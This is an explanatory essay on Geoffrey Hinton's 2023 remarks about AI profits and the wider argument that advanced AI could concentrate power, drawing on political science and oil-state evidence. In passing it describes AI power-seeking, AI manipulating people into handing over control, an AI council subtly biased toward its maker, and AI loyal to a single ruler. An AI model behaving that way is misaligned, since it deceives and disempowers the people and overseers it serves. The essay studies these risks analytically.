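# Hinton's 2023 warning and the risk that advanced AI concentrates power in a few hands

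## What Hinton said in 2023 about who would control and profit from AI

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group holds most power over a society and nobody outside that group can check or remove it. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this. The harm they describe comes from what owners of AI systems, or the rulers of a state, can do with systems that work as intended. This differs from the better-known fear that AI systems will escape human control altogether.

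Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies most of today's AI, voiced both kinds of worry in 2023. His exact words matter because readers can easily credit him with a stronger claim about power than he made that year.

Hinton is a British-born professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. In the 1980s he helped to develop backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks. The software compares the network's answer with the right one, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting the connections to reduce the error. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Journalists have called both Hinton and LeCun a "godfather of AI". Hinton spent ten years at Google and left in May 2023, aged 75, because he wanted to talk about the risks of AI without having to consider the effect on Google.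 In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in physics.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) described that year's frontier as a small number of systems that companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers. Compute is the computing power used to train and run such models, and its cost is one reason so few organisations build them. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In 2023, Hinton thought AI might overtake human intelligence within five to 20 years.

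An AI has operator alignment when it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, whether or not their aims are good. Hinton used the word "alignment" more broadly. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes him as wanting machines that do things "beneficial for us" even when they are smarter than we are. An AI that perfectly obeyed a dictator would have operator alignment but benefit hardly anyone except the dictator. Hinton saw part of this problem, since he complained that researchers would have to solve alignment in a world where bad actors want robot soldiers.

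### May and June 2023

On 3 May 2023, the week he left Google, Hinton spoke at some length about who would profit from AI at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* is a machine transcript of the session. Near the end, an audience member asked about the social and economic effects of AI over the next one to five years. Hinton answered that he was sounding the alarm about AI taking control and did not consider himself an expert on the rest. He then gave the example of an acquaintance who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take 25 minutes. Now ChatGPT writes it and the acquaintance checks it, which takes five minutes in total.

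Hinton expected many more cases like this and huge rises in productivity, though with some delay because people are slow to adopt new tools. He worried that these gains would put people out of work, making the rich richer and the poor poorer. He added that a wider gap makes a society more violent, and he seems to have cited the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, as a fairly good predictor of violence (the software-generated transcript has "duty index"). He thought a basic income, a regular payment to everybody, might reduce the harm.

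Hinton blamed politics for this rather than the machines. He said AI was being developed in a society "not designed to use it for everybody's good". When the next questioner asked whether he would keep his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models, he said he would. He thought the technology ought to be good and that the politics needed fixing.

This is a thin economic argument. Someone who can write letters five times as fast may lose the job, write more letters, or move to other work, and economists disagree about which to expect. Hinton described a worry and gave an anecdote, after saying that economics was not his field.

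However, Hinton's remarks at EmTech also suggest that the AI industry was more careful when it was more concentrated. He recalled that Google had the new language and image technology first, from about 2017, and kept it from the public for several years, partly to protect its reputation and partly because it could see the possible harm. He argued that such restraint is possible only when there is a single leader. Once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money, he said, Google had little choice but to compete.

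On 5 May, in an interview that Bennett and Cuevas published for the American broadcaster PBS, Hinton addressed the distribution of wealth in two sentences. He said higher productivity ought to help everybody, but there was a worry that "it might just help the rich".

He returned to the point in late June at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. According to Arab News, he said, "The wealth isn't going to go to the people doing the work," and added that it would go to the rich, which was very bad for society. Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph over bad* (2023) gives a slightly different wording, that AI would "make the rich richer and the poor poorer". Engadget's reporter also wrote that a "ruling class" might exploit AI to enrich itself, but did not put that phrase in quotation marks, so it may not be Hinton's.

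At Collision, Hinton offered "socialism" as the remedy. *Rage Against the Machine*, a December 2023 profile in Toronto Life, describes a visit to Downing Street at which he told a dozen of the British prime minister's advisers to consider a universal basic income, given all the jobs that AI would wipe out, and added, "Just don't tell Sunak it's called socialism."

In an earlier interview with the writer Martin Ford, which Gizmodo carried, Hinton had already called a basic income very sensible. He told Ford that he had moved to Canada because its taxes were higher. He thought governments should set things up so that people who pursue their own interests end up helping everyone, and that high taxes did this.

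### The October 2023 paper

In October Hinton and Bengio co-authored a paper that included a more political warning. Most of its 24 authors are computer scientists, but they also include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research group at Berkeley, dates the paper to 24 October. In a paragraph on risks to society as a whole, Bengio and colleagues warned that AI could entrench or worsen global inequities, especially "in the hands of a few powerful actors", and could make automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier. The group later revised the paper, but the warning was already in the October 2023 text.

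This is the closest Hinton came that year to discussing extreme power concentration. The sentence mentions both AI held by a few and the tools rulers use to keep populations down. But it is one sentence in a paper with two dozen signatories, and the paper's discussion of risk is mostly about autonomous AI that pursues goals nobody wanted.

Their recommendations follow the same emphasis. They asked the big technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to keep a register of models, protect whistleblowers, monitor supercomputers, and be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. Several of these measures would restrain a powerful company, but none limits how much of frontier AI one owner may hold. They also would not do much if the government itself were the danger,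 since it would issue the licences. They wrote that AI could bring immense benefits if people managed it carefully and shared it fairly, but they did not propose how to share it.

### Two phrases from elsewhere

Also in autumn 2023, a headline circulated online crediting an "AI godfather" with the warning that *AI one-percenters seizing power forever is the real doomsday scenario*. This was LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who was arguing against the sort of fear that Hinton was spreading. Tangermann reported LeCun's original post in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. In the post, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI, dismissed talk of runaway machines as fear-mongering, and called for AI systems that anyone could freely use and improve.

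The other phrase, "small elite", comes from a 2025 summary of an interview Hinton gave to the Financial Times. No known source from 2023 has him using it, and that year he talked about "the rich" instead.

### How much weight he gave it

The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* lists the six risks Hinton discussed at Collision: bias and discrimination, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, "battle robots" and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The list does not include concentration of power.

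Hinton's warning about battle robots comes closest to describing a concentration of power. He said that even without superintelligence, they would make it much easier for the rich to invade poor countries. (Hall (2023), in *Six Areas of Concern from the ‘Godfather of AI’*, writes that "rich companies" would do the invading, possibly a slip for "rich countries".) When Hinton talked that year about people misusing AI, he usually meant armies and autocrats, and he rarely mentioned shareholders. Fortune (2023) reported his remark that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build highly intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. The article also raised the problem of stopping a state like Russia from using AI to dominate its neighbours or its own people. A ruler who uses AI against his own people is much closer to extreme power concentration than a rich man who gets richer, but that concern came from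 the reporter rather than Hinton.

Hinton talked mostly about machines taking over, however. On PBS he briefly listed fake news, polarisation, lost jobs and gains for the rich before turning to "the risk that I want to talk about". He said that an AI with almost any goal will notice that more control makes the goal easier to reach, and that a machine much cleverer than people could manipulate them into handing control over. When 60 Minutes asked him in October to name the risks, he began with "a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much", but returned to takeover within a few exchanges (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). Fortune has since reported his estimate that superintelligence, once it exists, has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. In the 2023 interviews he gave no estimate of the chance that a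 few people would take the gains.

Hinton focused on takeover partly because it was a new worry for him. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* records that he had long disliked autonomous weapons and feared what bad actors might do with AI, but had more or less ignored the possibility of AI wiping people out. He also had tactical reasons. He told Bennett and Cuevas that plenty of others were already talking about jobs and bias, and he did not want to distract from them. He also thought governments could cooperate against a machine takeover because it threatened the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, much as nuclear war had.

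That last reason doesn't apply well to wealth and power. Hinton hoped for cooperation because everybody was in the same boat. If a few people stand to gain enormously from AI that obeys them, they are not in the same boat as everybody else, and that reason to expect them to cooperate no longer holds.

Some who knew Hinton thought he gave too much weight to extinction and too little to other risks. Nick Frosst, his first employee at Google's Toronto laboratory and later a co-founder of Cohere, told Toronto Life that talk of extinction made it hard to discuss anything else. Frosst would rather have heard that governments were thinking about the job market.

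### The firmer forecast of 2025

By 2025 Hinton was putting the economic worry more strongly. In February the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Could Outsmart, Manipulate Humanity and Worsen Inequality* (2025) to its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the entry, Hinton warns that unchecked AI may concentrate wealth, deepen inequality and fuel political extremism. An AI wrote the summary, so it is poor evidence of his exact words. Still, the warning about extremism goes further than his mention of general violence at EmTech, because it gives inequality a political consequence.

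In September 2025, Hinton told the Financial Times that rich people were going to use AI to replace workers, and that he expected huge numbers of people to lose their jobs while profits soared. "It will make a few people much richer and most people poorer," he said in the passage that Fortune (2025) quoted. He had dropped the "might" he used in the PBS interview. He had also complained vaguely about politics before, but now he named a cause: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." In May 2023 he had brought up capitalism only to explain why Google and Microsoft could not stop racing each other, and now he also held it responsible for who would win and lose. In August 2025, he had told Fortune that AI companies cared more about short-term profits than about the long-term consequences of their work.

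The mechanism had hardly changed since the letters of complaint. Employers replace people with machines, and the owners keep the savings.

### From money to power

Nearly all of these remarks are about money. A country where a few people are very rich and most are poor is unhappy and perhaps violent, but its voters may still be able to tax the rich. Hinton's remedies, a basic income and high taxes, depend on this, because both need a government able to collect from the people who own the machines.

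An argument for extreme power concentration has to explain how wealth from AI would turn into power that elections, courts and strikes cannot limit. It also has to explain why that power would last, when so many fortunes and dictatorships have not. Hinton explained neither in 2023. The October paper mentions surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare, but it does not explain how a few people would use these tools to gain control or keep it.

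David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's who works on AI safety at the University of Toronto, supplied part of the missing argument. He told Toronto Life that people who provide value to almost nobody are likely to lose their influence in the long run. He was describing a civilisation that gradually hands its decisions to machines, but his observation applies equally if the machines have owners.

*Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fuller version of this scenario. In it, the leading AI projects come to run millions of superintelligent systems, which displace human workers, and most people lose their economic and political power as a result. The systems then spread through the economy, the government and the military, until the goals built into them shape the future more than anything else does. A tiny number of people may have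 chosen those goals. Hinton's remarks about jobs and profits cover the displaced workers and the rich owners, but not the spread of AI through the government and the military.

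## What extreme concentration of power means

In 2023 Hinton worried about rich people getting richer and about autocrats with robot soldiers. These worries involve two kinds of power. One is the ability to get things done, such as curing a disease or running a warehouse. The other is the ability to make people do what they would rather not do, such as paying a tax or fighting in a war. Someone can have much of one and little of the other, like a surgeon who can do a great deal but commands hardly anyone.

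Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, distinguishes political power from "the power to get stuff done". She thinks AI could concentrate the latter, and that political power might then follow. It need not, because a company with ten million AI workers may still pay its taxes and obey the courts.

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the historical sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they otherwise would not. He similarly distinguishes distributive power, which people exercise over others, from collective power, which they gain by cooperating. Most relationships involve both. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but need each other to earn anything. In the twentieth century, people became so much better at drawing resources from nature that the world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion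 in 2010, and the average lifespan doubled.

People can become more powerful collectively without anyone gaining control over anyone else. Hadshar made a similar point about AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that if it made everyone far more capable, there might be no reason to worry about concentration. But she expects the rich to have much more compute than other people and to get more work out of each dollar they spend on it.

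### Four sources of power

Mann argues that societies form around four sources of power. Ideological power, which religions and political movements have drawn on, comes from people's need for meaning and shared norms. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume things. The sociologist Domhoff summarises the other two in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power belongs to the state, whose main function is to regulate a territory by making rules and settling disputes.

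Most theorists treat the army as part of the state. Mann separates them, and in *An Anatomy of Power* Hall and Schroeder call this the most distinctive part of his model. Domhoff gives the historical reasons for it. The earliest states had little or no military capability, and most later ones did not control every armed force on their territory. Some armies made conquests that no state had ordered. Even an army that officially answers to the government can overthrow it, so it matters who gives the orders when the soldiers are machines.

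Domhoff compares power to energy because people who hold one kind of power can turn it into another. In late medieval Europe, merchants wanted larger markets and protection from bandits, so they lent kings the money to raise armies. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined infantry with spears beat mounted nobles in a series of battles. The nobles had until then kept their peasants down with their own forces, but now they depended on the state for a standing army of foot soldiers.

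Turning money into other kinds of power is usually slow. A billionaire who wants to turn money into work has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it. Hadshar points out that organisations stop gaining from extra staff beyond a certain size, and that it takes a long time to raise more humans. An owner of AI could add workers by copying the AI, as fast as the supply of compute allowed. If Hadshar is right, AI would make its owners richer and also make their money easier to turn into other kinds of power.

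Mann's work gives a reason for doubt. He argues that science has enormously increased what people can do together but has given scientists little power over anybody else. Physicists worked out how to release nuclear energy, but governments, armies and companies took charge of it. The builders of the best AI might likewise end up working for people who are already powerful. That would limit the builders' own power, but it would not make people living under a dictatorship any safer. Mann also holds that no single source of power can determine the whole structure of a society, so a group with only money would need other sources of power to control one.

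### Three definitions and three tests

Researchers were writing about AI and lasting tyranny before Hinton left Google. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) mentioned an extremely long-lasting totalitarian regime as one way AI could affect the far future. But in discussing power and inequality, they treated political power and wealth together and left open whether AI would make society more or less equal.

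In June 2023, the month Hinton spoke at Collision, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warned more bluntly of "extreme, and perhaps irreversible concentration of power". The three Center for AI Safety researchers thought that persuasive AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might together allow a small group to lock in its control over society. Totalitarian governments have needed millions of willing functionaries to watch everybody else, but with AI they could manage with far fewer. Such regimes have often been vulnerable when the dictator died, whereas AI is hard to "kill" and could keep the leadership going. The researchers also worried that a corporation with powerful AI might gain so much influence over politics that citizens' voices no longer counted.

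One of the routes to tyranny that Hendrycks and colleagues describe begins with good intentions. A government that fears terrorists will use AI puts its population under intense surveillance and restricts AI to a trusted minority, which nobody can then dislodge. Hendrycks and colleagues came much closer to a full argument about power than Hinton did in 2023, but their discussion is short and consists mostly of things that AI "could" or "may" do.

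Hadshar (2025) defines extreme concentration of power as a situation in which a small number of people can make all the important decisions about the future, with no effective oversight. This standard is very demanding because, as she says, not even the most powerful government makes all those decisions today. A group that seized one state would therefore have taken only a step towards meeting it.

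Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* focuses on the people who lose out. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. Power is extremely concentrated, in their definition, when AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough of it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the new order is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or ideological, a list that closely resembles Mann's. They also require that the group actually use its power to disempower others. This makes a ruler who could crush everybody but hasn't yet done so an awkward case, because his subjects already depend on his goodwill.

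These accounts suggest three tests:

- How few people hold most of the power?
- Can anybody outside the group check or remove them?
- Will the arrangement last?

A dictatorship that nobody can check is an extreme concentration of power while it stands, even if it collapses after ten years. Lock-in goes further and means that rulers, institutions or values have become practically impossible to change for a very long time. Hendrycks and colleagues treated permanence as a possibility, while Stead and Hobbs made entrenchment part of the definition. It seems better to keep durability out of the definition, because a regime can do terrible harm in a decade.

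None of the tests has a sharp cut-off. In Hadshar's worst scenarios, a handful of people control every important political decision. In milder ones, a fairly broad set of organisations is in control and elections no longer make much difference.

### Hard cases

Suppose one company supplies nearly all the AI in a country, but a court can order its break-up. A few executives hold great economic power, but this is not an extreme concentration of power because somebody outside the company can take it away. The court must be able to do this in practice, though. In an invented story in the 80,000 Hours profile, two companies plan a merger that would give them 60% of the compute used for American AI. The president proposes to block it. A government council then produces economic models that predict collapse and a Chinese lead if he does, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI runs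 on one of the merging companies' technology and subtly favours that company. The president had the authority to stop the merger, but he relied on that technology to predict the consequences.

An oil monarchy comes closer, because a royal family that lives off oil revenue, appoints the ministers and commands the police can rule without asking its subjects for much. If nobody in the country can restrain or remove the family, power there is extremely concentrated. This still falls short of Hadshar's standard, because the family decides little of what happens in the rest of the world. The family's power is also not locked in, because the king will die, his sons may fight over the throne, and the soldiers may change sides.

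A founder with a majority of the votes in an AI company can overrule the other shareholders, but those votes give the founder no authority outside the company. The state can tax and regulate the company, customers can leave, and employees can resign or talk to the press. Stead and Hobbs note that company leaders, like heads of state, have had to rely on senior colleagues who could turn against them, and that loyal AI could make those colleagues unnecessary. A founder who replaced them would escape one important check but would still be far from ruling a society.

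An elected leader whose civil service consists of AI is harder to judge. If the systems follow the law, they will refuse an order to cancel the next election. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state might instead push for systems trained to be loyal to him personally. Open obedience of an AI workforce to one person or a small group is called singular loyalty. A president with such officials could win fair elections and govern decently for years, and his country would look like any other democracy on most days, but voters could remove him only while he allowed it.

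Power can also become extremely concentrated without military force, while elections continue but no longer decide anything. In another of Hadshar's scenarios, political parties use biased AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by promising better handouts, and the voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

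In a final hypothetical society, AI systems run the economy, the government and the army, and no human can overrule them. People have lost control, perhaps for good, but no small group of people has gained it. This danger is different from extreme concentration of power, though it may come about in a similar way.

### What it is not

Income inequality is about how money is distributed. In 2025, according to the 80,000 Hours profile, more than 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men were worth around $1 trillion. Yet more than two billion people lived in electoral democracies, and no company had revenue equal to 1% of world output. Walmart had the largest, at about 0.6%. That figure overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because its revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from suppliers, which GDP does not count twice.

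Market concentration concerns who sells a product. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. A company with that large a share can charge high prices and choose whom to supply first, but it cannot jail its critics. Its position starts to matter for political power when governments and armies cannot function without its product.

AI takeover means that AI systems seize power for themselves. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Hadshar's at the research organisation Forethought, has compared this threat with that of a coup by people who use AI. In both scenarios, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned and power-seeking, or for a small group that controls it. The AI needs much the same abilities in both, such as strategy, hacking and command of weapons. Some defences therefore work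 against both, including audits that look for signs that a person or an AI has tampered with a system's goals.

One important difference is that an AI takeover requires AI that defies its operators, while a coup by people requires AI that obeys them. A reliable way to make AI obey would remove much of the danger of takeover, but it would also give a would-be dictator dependable soldiers. Conversely, as Hadshar observes, people may hesitate to use AI to seize power if it might turn on them. The two dangers can also overlap. For example, a dictator might believe he was in command while his AI advisers steered his every decision.

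Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone seizing power. It may leave no human in charge. If it instead leaves a few owners or officials in charge, the result is an extreme concentration of power. Hadshar also counts sudden, deliberate seizures as extreme concentration of power, so the two ideas only partly overlap.

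### The argument in five premises

None of these researchers sets out the case in exactly this form, but their claims fit together as follows:

1. Power has been spread because the powerful need many people, and AI can end that need.
2. Few will control the best AI.
3. They can turn that control into rule over a state.
4. They can make their rule last.
5. The result would be a catastrophe.

The whole argument rests on the assumption of operator alignment, meaning that advanced AI will obey the people who operate it. A sceptic who thinks nobody will be able to make it obey has a reason to reject the argument, though AI that nobody can control would also be dangerous.

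Premise 1 combines a claim about history with a prediction. Someone can agree that kings needed soldiers and taxpayers but doubt that AI will replace enough people. Hadshar accepts that if some tasks still require humans, those tasks could become the economy's bottleneck and make human labour more valuable. She adds that this might be temporary, and that the owners of capital could gain even more in the meantime.

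A sceptic can deny premise 2 by pointing to competition. If no developer gains a lasting lead, many companies may sell models of similar quality, and ordinary people may use them too. Even then, a dictator with last year's AI may be able to replace his informers and riot police, because he only has to be stronger than his own subjects. Premise 2 matters more to the risk that a company takes over a state or that one state dominates the rest.

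Premise 3 is the easiest for a sceptic to challenge. Voters, journalists, judges and rival billionaires all have power now, and nearly all of them would lose it. Hadshar expects them to fight "tooth and nail", and she says that having very good AI does not automatically put anybody in charge of an institution. But she replies that existing checks and balances developed in a world that runs on human labour, where no one is vastly more capable than everyone else, and that they might fail in a different world. This worry is reasonable, but it does not show how they would fail.

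Someone who accepts all this can still reject premise 4 by arguing that rulers die, quarrel with their allies and lose wars. The danger would then be smaller but still serious, since even an ordinary tyranny is very bad. Premise 5 is partly a moral claim. Hadshar mentions that people without political power might still be very well off materially, and that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents, but she does not find these points especially compelling.

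A person can find each of the five premises likely and still think the conclusion is unlikely. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33%. The total risk could be higher than that, because the case of the dictator with last year's AI does not depend on premise 2.

Premises 1 and 2 can both be true in a country that remains a democracy. Suppose machines do nearly all the work and three companies own the best machines. Parliament taxes those companies heavily and pays everybody an income, the courts enforce the law against the companies' owners, and the army answers to an elected government. Ownership there is extraordinarily unequal, but voters can still change who governs and how much tax the companies pay. That would last only as long as parliament kept serving people whose labour, taxes and military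 service it no longer needed.

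## Why rulers have needed their people, and what automation would change

A parliament might go on serving people it no longer needed. How likely that is depends on why governments serve people now. Political scientists have mostly explained this by people's ability to help or harm a ruler.

### Supporters, rebels and taxpayers

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that a ruler wants above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition is about half of those who vote, or somewhat fewer under some electoral systems. In a military dictatorship, the coalition may be a few dozen officers.

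Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping supporters happy. If he needs 100 officers, he can give each of them $1 million, which would please them more than a hospital would. If he needs ten million voters, the same money comes to only $10 each, so he does better to spend it on something they can all use, such as clean water. Even a selfish politician will therefore provide public services when he depends on a large coalition of supporters. A dictator who can recruit his 100 supporters from a million party members can also pay them less to stay loyal, because anyone who deserts to a rival is unlikely to get a place in the rival's coalition.

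In this theory, the size of the coalition depends mainly on a country's political institutions. Automation does not change how many votes it takes to win an election, so it gives an elected government no direct reason to abandon voters who have lost their jobs. But a dictator's coalition consists largely of people who work for him, such as generals, police chiefs and senior officials, and he could dismiss some of them if machines did their work.

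In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson try to explain why an elite would agree to elections. In their model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority that can threaten a revolution from time to time, perhaps during a war or a slump. The elite can use repression or promise to share its wealth. But the majority knows that the elite can break its promise once the threat has passed. Giving people the vote solves this problem because they can continue to set taxes after that. The elite will extend the vote when it expects to be better off under democracy than after either revolution or repression.

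Automation could make a general strike less threatening, because employers would need fewer workers, and machines might make repression easier. Acemoglu and Robinson also say that an elite may overthrow democracy in a coup to regain power if it finds taxes too heavy.

Rulers need money as well as public order. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, summarise an old argument that this need leads to representative government. A merchant who can move his business abroad, or hide it from the tax collector, will want some assurance about how the ruler spends his taxes, and an assembly with real powers can give it. The people who can most easily withhold their money have the most bargaining power. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, the same reasoning suggests that the government would answer to those companies.

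Historians developed this account from early modern England and France, and it may not hold everywhere. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments explain how they spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy.

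### When people add less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and others, including Hinton's Toronto colleague David Duvenaud, extend this reasoning to AI. They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is explicit, through actions such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, because economies and states cannot run without human work and thought. They suspect that the implicit kind has more effect, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

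Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments also rely on people to pay most taxes voluntarily. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion, and even a totalitarian regime has to find people to staff its security services. The researchers expect AI to replace people in all these roles without anyone planning it, because companies and countries that insist on human workers would fall behind those that don't.

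They mention in passing that earlier writers worried more about a small group gaining the power that everyone else lost. Premise 1 depends only on the part of their account in which most people lose their leverage, and it does not specify who would gain power.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have done their programmers' laundry because programmers were scarce and made them a lot of money. Drago and Laine expect the powerful to stop investing in people once AI brings in the money instead, much as some governments with oil do, and they call this the intelligence curse.

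Suppose a ruler takes 40% of everything the country produces and spends 30 units on schools, clinics and roads. If these services raise people's output by 120, his revenue rises by 48, leaving him 18 better off. He would provide them even if he cared nothing for his subjects. Now suppose machines do most of the work, and the same services raise people's output by only 20. His revenue rises by 8, leaving him 22 worse off. At this tax rate, the services pay for themselves only if they raise output by more than 75, which is 30 divided by 0.4.

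Whether the ruler gains by closing the schools and clinics depends on how much people add to output when he spends money on them, not on how rich AI makes the state. Suppose AI produces 5,000 by itself and the ruler collects 2,000 of that. He collects the 2,000 whether or not people are educated and healthy, so closing the schools and clinics still saves him 22.

However, the 22 is now only about 1% of his revenue, whereas it would be 11% for a ruler with a revenue of 200. A rich ruler might well pay it out of kindness, to win an election, or to avoid riots. AI could also make the services cheaper. If software did most of the teaching and diagnosis and cut the cost of the services from 30 to below 8, they would pay for themselves again.

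States would lose one good reason to provide services, but saving 1% of the budget is a weak reason to withdraw them, so Drago and Laine go too far when they say that states would have an incentive "to decimate public funding". The more serious problem is that people would depend on what the government chose to give them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government which distributes the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over its citizens while they lose their leverage over it.

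### Evidence from the oil states

Oil-rich countries offer the closest thing to a test. A rentier state gets most of its income from abroad, usually from oil, so it can fund itself without taxing its own people much. If rulers answer to their people because they need their taxes, oil should make countries less democratic.

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He used each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, to predict how democratic it would be five years later, allowing for its income, religion, OECD membership and previous level of democracy. An increase of one standard deviation in oil exports lowered the predicted democracy score by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 10. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Angola, the reduction was about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops, which employ many more people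 and put less money straight into the treasury, did not.

Ross's result has two weaknesses. Many of the countries with the most oil are Arab monarchies, which might have been undemocratic even without oil, and his estimate of oil's effect shrank by about 60% when he controlled for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula. He also reports in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time and so removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as culture or colonial history.

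In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued this second point using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They also compared each country with itself over time in a larger sample, and again found no sign of a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the 1970s. Few countries produced much oil before 1950, and foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at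 more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Many oil states had also become somewhat more democratic, so oil did not appear to have held them back when Haber and Menaldo compared them with their own past. But the rest of the world had democratised faster.

Andersen and Ross found a moderate effect. When oil income rises by one standard deviation, about $2,600 per person a year, a country's democracy score falls over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change in the industry is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Such sensitivity to the choice of year is a little worrying. They think the true effect on dictatorships is larger, because their figures also include democracies, which oil does not seem to harm. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. If it was, the lesson for AI is that the political effect depends on whether the government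 gets the money.

Later researchers have not settled the dispute. In 2017, Lall used statistical methods to fill in missing data, and his results supported Andersen and Ross. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* used petroleum geology, which no government can alter, to separate the effect of oil from the effect of politics on drilling. It reports that oil holds back both democracy and the state's ability to raise taxes, and that simpler methods often understate the harm. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy and freedom. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled earlier studies and found a real negative association between oil and democracy that varied a good deal by region and institutions.

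Scholars agree more about oil's effect on dictatorships. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. There are exceptions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that Indonesia and Mexico both became democracies at the end of the twentieth century while producing a lot of oil, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

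Wiens and colleagues used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 to estimate how a country's dependence on resource income affected its later chance of being a democracy. They tested dictatorships and democracies separately. If a dictatorship with fairly low dependence, like Egypt, had a 5% chance of being a democracy the next year, doubling its dependence would lower that chance to 3.8%. In a dictatorship as dependent as Saudi Arabia, a lasting 10% rise in dependence would cut the chance of democracy ten years later by more than half. They found no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies remained democracies.

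### What Norway can tell us

Norway is a common example of a democracy that survived oil. Before oil was found there, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It put the oil money into a fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, found a similar pattern across 12 countries that had oil shocks, comparing each with a weighted mixture of similar countries that had none. Oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic.

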